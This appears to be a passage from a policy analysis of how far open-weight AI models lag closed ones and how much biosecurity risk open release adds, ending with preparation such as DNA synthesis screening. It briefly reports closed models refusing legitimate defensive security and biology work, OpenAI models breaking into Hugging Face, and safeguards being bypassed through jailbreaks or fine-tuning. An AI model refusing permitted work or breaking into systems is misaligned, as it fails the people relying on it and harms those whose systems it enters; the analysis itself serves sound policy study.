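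A company that stopped publishing weights altogether would matter more, but perhaps less than expected, because the date of public availability depends on whichever developer publishes first. Suppose three developers will have equally capable models ready in January, February and April. If the January developer keeps its weights private, the public waits one more month. The wait grows to three months only if the February developer also keeps its weights private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly notes, in discussing safety standards, that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous to release.

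The supply of open-weight developers looks fairly healthy. Teran wrote in spring 2026 that Alibaba might be moving towards closed releases, but the American companies Nvidia and Reflection have since released new open models, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. However, a government could stop many developers at once. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban and decided against it.

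Developers can also hold back a single ability. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model. According to Constantin, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing the material cancelled only a small part of the improvement. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's rival open-weight model already scored 85.7%, so the removal probably did little to limit what the public could get.

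If open-weight developers did the same in biology, but more thoroughly, their models could fall further behind in biology while the general lag stayed the same. A projection based on coding scores would then give a date much too early.

#### A gap that widens or narrows

Adding a fixed lag assumes that the gap stays the same while open-weight models catch up. If the lag is L months at the start and changes by g months every month, the wait becomes:

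- wait = L / (1 − g)

If the lag is 4 months and grows by a quarter of a month each month, the wait is 4 / 0.75, or about 5.3 months. If it shrinks at the same rate, the wait is 3.2 months. The correction is small for short lags, but a 10-month lag growing at that rate would mean a wait of more than 13 months.

Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are catching up with closed ones on long tasks. Using data collected by METR, Mozilla estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months, and that the length of task a model can manage doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. The lag is therefore about 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, which means they can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Open models, at their own rate, would take about 3.1 months to grow by that factor. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, though, and small errors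 in either growth rate would change the result a good deal.

In biology, however, open models could fall further behind. Teran expects private datasets to widen the divide between open and proprietary tools. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, and offered it only through a trusted access programme. An open-weight model could match OpenAI's general models and still lack the specialised training that makes GPT-Rosalind useful.

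#### Limits on chips and distillation

Governments could try to lengthen the lag by restricting the chips that open-weight developers use. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that the existing limits matter to at least some developers. But Teran finds that American export controls have had limited effect on the pace of AI development abroad.

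New chip limits might take several months to show up in the lag, because developers who already have a strong base model can apparently improve it considerably before they need to train another. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 and gained 7 points on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The limits would still matter eventually, because Moonshot says its improvements took much more computing power than before.

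Developers of closed models could also try to prevent distillation. Preventing it would lengthen the lag if much of the progress in open-weight models comes from distillation, but no one has established how much does.

#### Answering questions and carrying out long tasks

A model can lag behind the best closed models by quite different amounts on different skills. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known security flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports that in the joint American and British test, Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

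The same distinction matters in biology, so it would be sensible to date single answers and sustained help separately. For Astra, January might be reasonable for the quality of single answers and April for sustained help, although the two dates could be much closer together based on Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months.

### Whether open availability adds much risk

Suppose an open-weight model does match a closed one on the projected date. How much danger this adds depends on what people could already do. A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Score the help available to a determined person from 0 to 100, where:

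- C is the help they can get from closed products despite the safeguards
- O is the help they can get from the new open-weight model, modified if necessary
- B is the help they can get from everything else, including older open-weight models

If people use whichever source helps most, the new model adds O − max(C, B), or nothing if that is negative.

Suppose a closed model could provide 60 points of help, but its safeguards limit people to 20, and everything else provides 10. Releasing an open-weight model that provides 45 points adds 25. If weak safeguards already let people get 40 points from the closed model, the same release adds only 5. After the release, tightening the closed model's safeguards from 20 points to 5 would not reduce the help available, because people could still get 45 from the open-weight model.

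#### The case that closed safeguards protect little

SecureBio argues that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security once capable and permissive open-weight models are free, and the last step of the example shows why. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, argues that open-weight models deserve at least as much attention as access to closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The main problem it describes is the loss of monitoring, since a model running on someone's own computer usually leaves no record that anyone else can see.

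Some leaders of closed-model companies share part of this worry. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that open models "potentially present a higher risk", though he wants safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. After the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would make the threat grow much faster. Both companies compete with open-weight developers and so have a commercial interest in this view, which is a reason to check their evidence but doesn't make them wrong. Brockman's warning was about hacking, so applying it to biology requires a separate argument.

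Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, because tests may not reveal that a model is dangerous until after its release. This is a fair argument for testing before publication, but a weaker one for assuming that a particular model is dangerous, since it applies equally to every model that has caused no harm.

Safeguards on closed models protect little against someone who would otherwise use an equally helpful open-weight model. But while the best open-weight model is less helpful than a closed model without safeguards, they prevent people from getting the extra help. In the example, removing the safeguards entirely would raise the available help from 45 to 60. Safeguards also stop people who would misuse a convenient product but wouldn't look for a modified model.

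#### Closed safeguards already leak

The first sceptical reply is that people can already get dangerous help from closed products. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from an open-weight developer, point out that people have misused closed systems through their ordinary interfaces, and that customers can sometimes override safeguards through the provider's own fine-tuning service. They consider an open-weight model's added risk minimal if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI models, mostly closed ones, to plan attacks.

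In the simple model, this is the claim that C is already high. Bengio and colleagues found that attempts to get round safeguards still succeed fairly often, which gives the argument some support. But the provider of a closed product can fix the weakness, ban the account and perhaps alert the authorities. Getting through may also take many attempts, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice. C can therefore fall over time, unlike O, which never falls after a release.

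This reply is most convincing for a closed product with weak safeguards. It is less convincing as evidence that releasing an open-weight equivalent of a well-protected model would be harmless, because the equivalent adds more to risk when the closed model's safeguards are stronger.

#### Laboratory skill is the limit

Another reply is that better advice won't help people who can't do the laboratory work. Teran sees a significant constraint in the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what people or machines can do in a laboratory. The 2025 trial gives this reply some support, since few volunteers in either group completed the core tasks. The later finding that models often gave wrong advice weakens the reply, because better models would remove that part of the problem.

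The need for laboratory skill is a good reason to doubt that a new open-weight model will let many novices succeed. It is much less reassuring about trained biologists, who already have that skill and might mainly need help with planning or an unfamiliar technique.

The constraint may not last either. Teran's experts expect systems within two to five years that design molecules, test them in a laboratory and learn from the results in a continuous cycle, which might remove the need for much of today's expertise. Because people keep the weights they download, a model that is harmless in 2027 could become more useful once such laboratories exist. If developers keep publishing better models, anyone with access to such a laboratory in 2030 would probably use a newer one, and the old release would add little. The old weights could matter for much longer if developers stop.

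#### Few people can run the largest models

Tse and colleagues also argue that the risk from frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Download figures fit this argument. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, models with over 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of all-time Hugging Face downloads among models of known size, while those with under 1 billion account for 83%.

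Those percentages don't show how many people use large models, though. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The host can monitor what customers ask, but it doesn't have to, and customers can choose another host. People can also rent the computers needed to run a large model instead of buying them.

Modified copies remove most of the need for expertise, but memory still limits who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately at home. That limit is temporary. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tom's Hardware reports that it uses a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation. We could treat the hardware limit as delaying access by perhaps several months for ordinary users and hardly at all for a well-funded group. The delay reduces the number of people who could misuse a model,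 but the few who still could may be the most capable.

#### Benefits that count on the other side

A release that adds some danger can still be worthwhile if it also makes people safer. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on closed American frontier models led them to refuse to help, Axios reports.

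Biologists make a similar complaint in Teran's interviews, which suggest that closed models' safeguards often restrict beneficial work. Researchers can adapt an open-weight model's refusals to their needs and run the model on their own computers, which is useful when patient data can't leave a hospital. Tse and colleagues also stress the value of open weights for safety research, since outsiders can check a developer's claims, study how the model works internally, and test attacks under realistic conditions. Much of the evidence about how well safeguards survive retraining exists only because researchers had access to model weights.

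Open-weight models probably help defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A programmer can use a model to find a flaw and then send out a fix within days. Biological weaknesses are, in Teran's words, "drastically harder to patch", since immune systems can't be updated as software can and vaccines take time to make and distribute. Open-weight models may help scientists develop those vaccines, but the risk begins when the models are released, before the vaccines are available.

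Tse and colleagues want open-weight models to face stricter thresholds than closed ones, and Özcan and colleagues want openness wherever developers can demonstrate safety. Both groups think the decision to release weights should depend on the model, unlike people who reject or welcome all open releases. In the simple model, this requires estimating C and B before each release. The tests of models' refusals suggest that B is already fairly high for basic questions, since permissive open-weight models answer most of them. For help at GPT-6 Astra's level, B may still be much lower, so the first open-weight model to reach that level could add considerably more to risk than the second.

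### Using the lag to prepare

The lag is the period after a closed model has shown an ability and before a model with that ability is free to download. Whatever the right estimate of risk, this period gives people time to build defences that work no matter which model an attacker uses.

DNA synthesis screening is the clearest example. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Someone with perfect advice from an open-weight model may still need to place such an order. This screening stays in place even if someone modifies the model to remove its refusal training.

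In the United States, screening was still voluntary in spring 2026. On 4 February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require companies to screen orders and verify their customers. Teran thought it unclear whether the bill would advance in the next 6 to 18 months. Even 6 months is longer than the shortest lag in the Astra projection, so if legislators wait until a closed model has been shown to be dangerous, the first open-weight equivalent will probably be available before they act.

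If a defence takes D months to put in place and work begins when the closed model comes out, the period of exposure is:

- exposure = D − L, or zero if the lag is longer

If work on a 12-month defence starts when the closed model is released, there are 8 months of exposure if open-weight models catch up after 4 months, and 2 months if they catch up after 10. Starting 4 months before the release, in response to early warning signs, cuts the exposure to 4 months and zero, respectively. A late defence is still worth having because it also applies to every later model.

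By the same reasoning, a two-week delay in publishing weights helps much more with software security than with biology. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and software developers can fix some flaws in two weeks. Two weeks is far too short to pass a screening law or stockpile medicines. An AI developer worried about biology would need to hold back weights for months for the delay to be useful, and its rivals would need to do the same.

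Screening usually looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and analysts cited by Teran warn that AI design tools could produce dangerous sequences that don't. Current proposals recommend exploring methods that predict a sequence's function. During the lag, screening companies could use closed models under supervision to look for sequences their systems miss, and fix those weaknesses before anyone can run an equally capable model unobserved.
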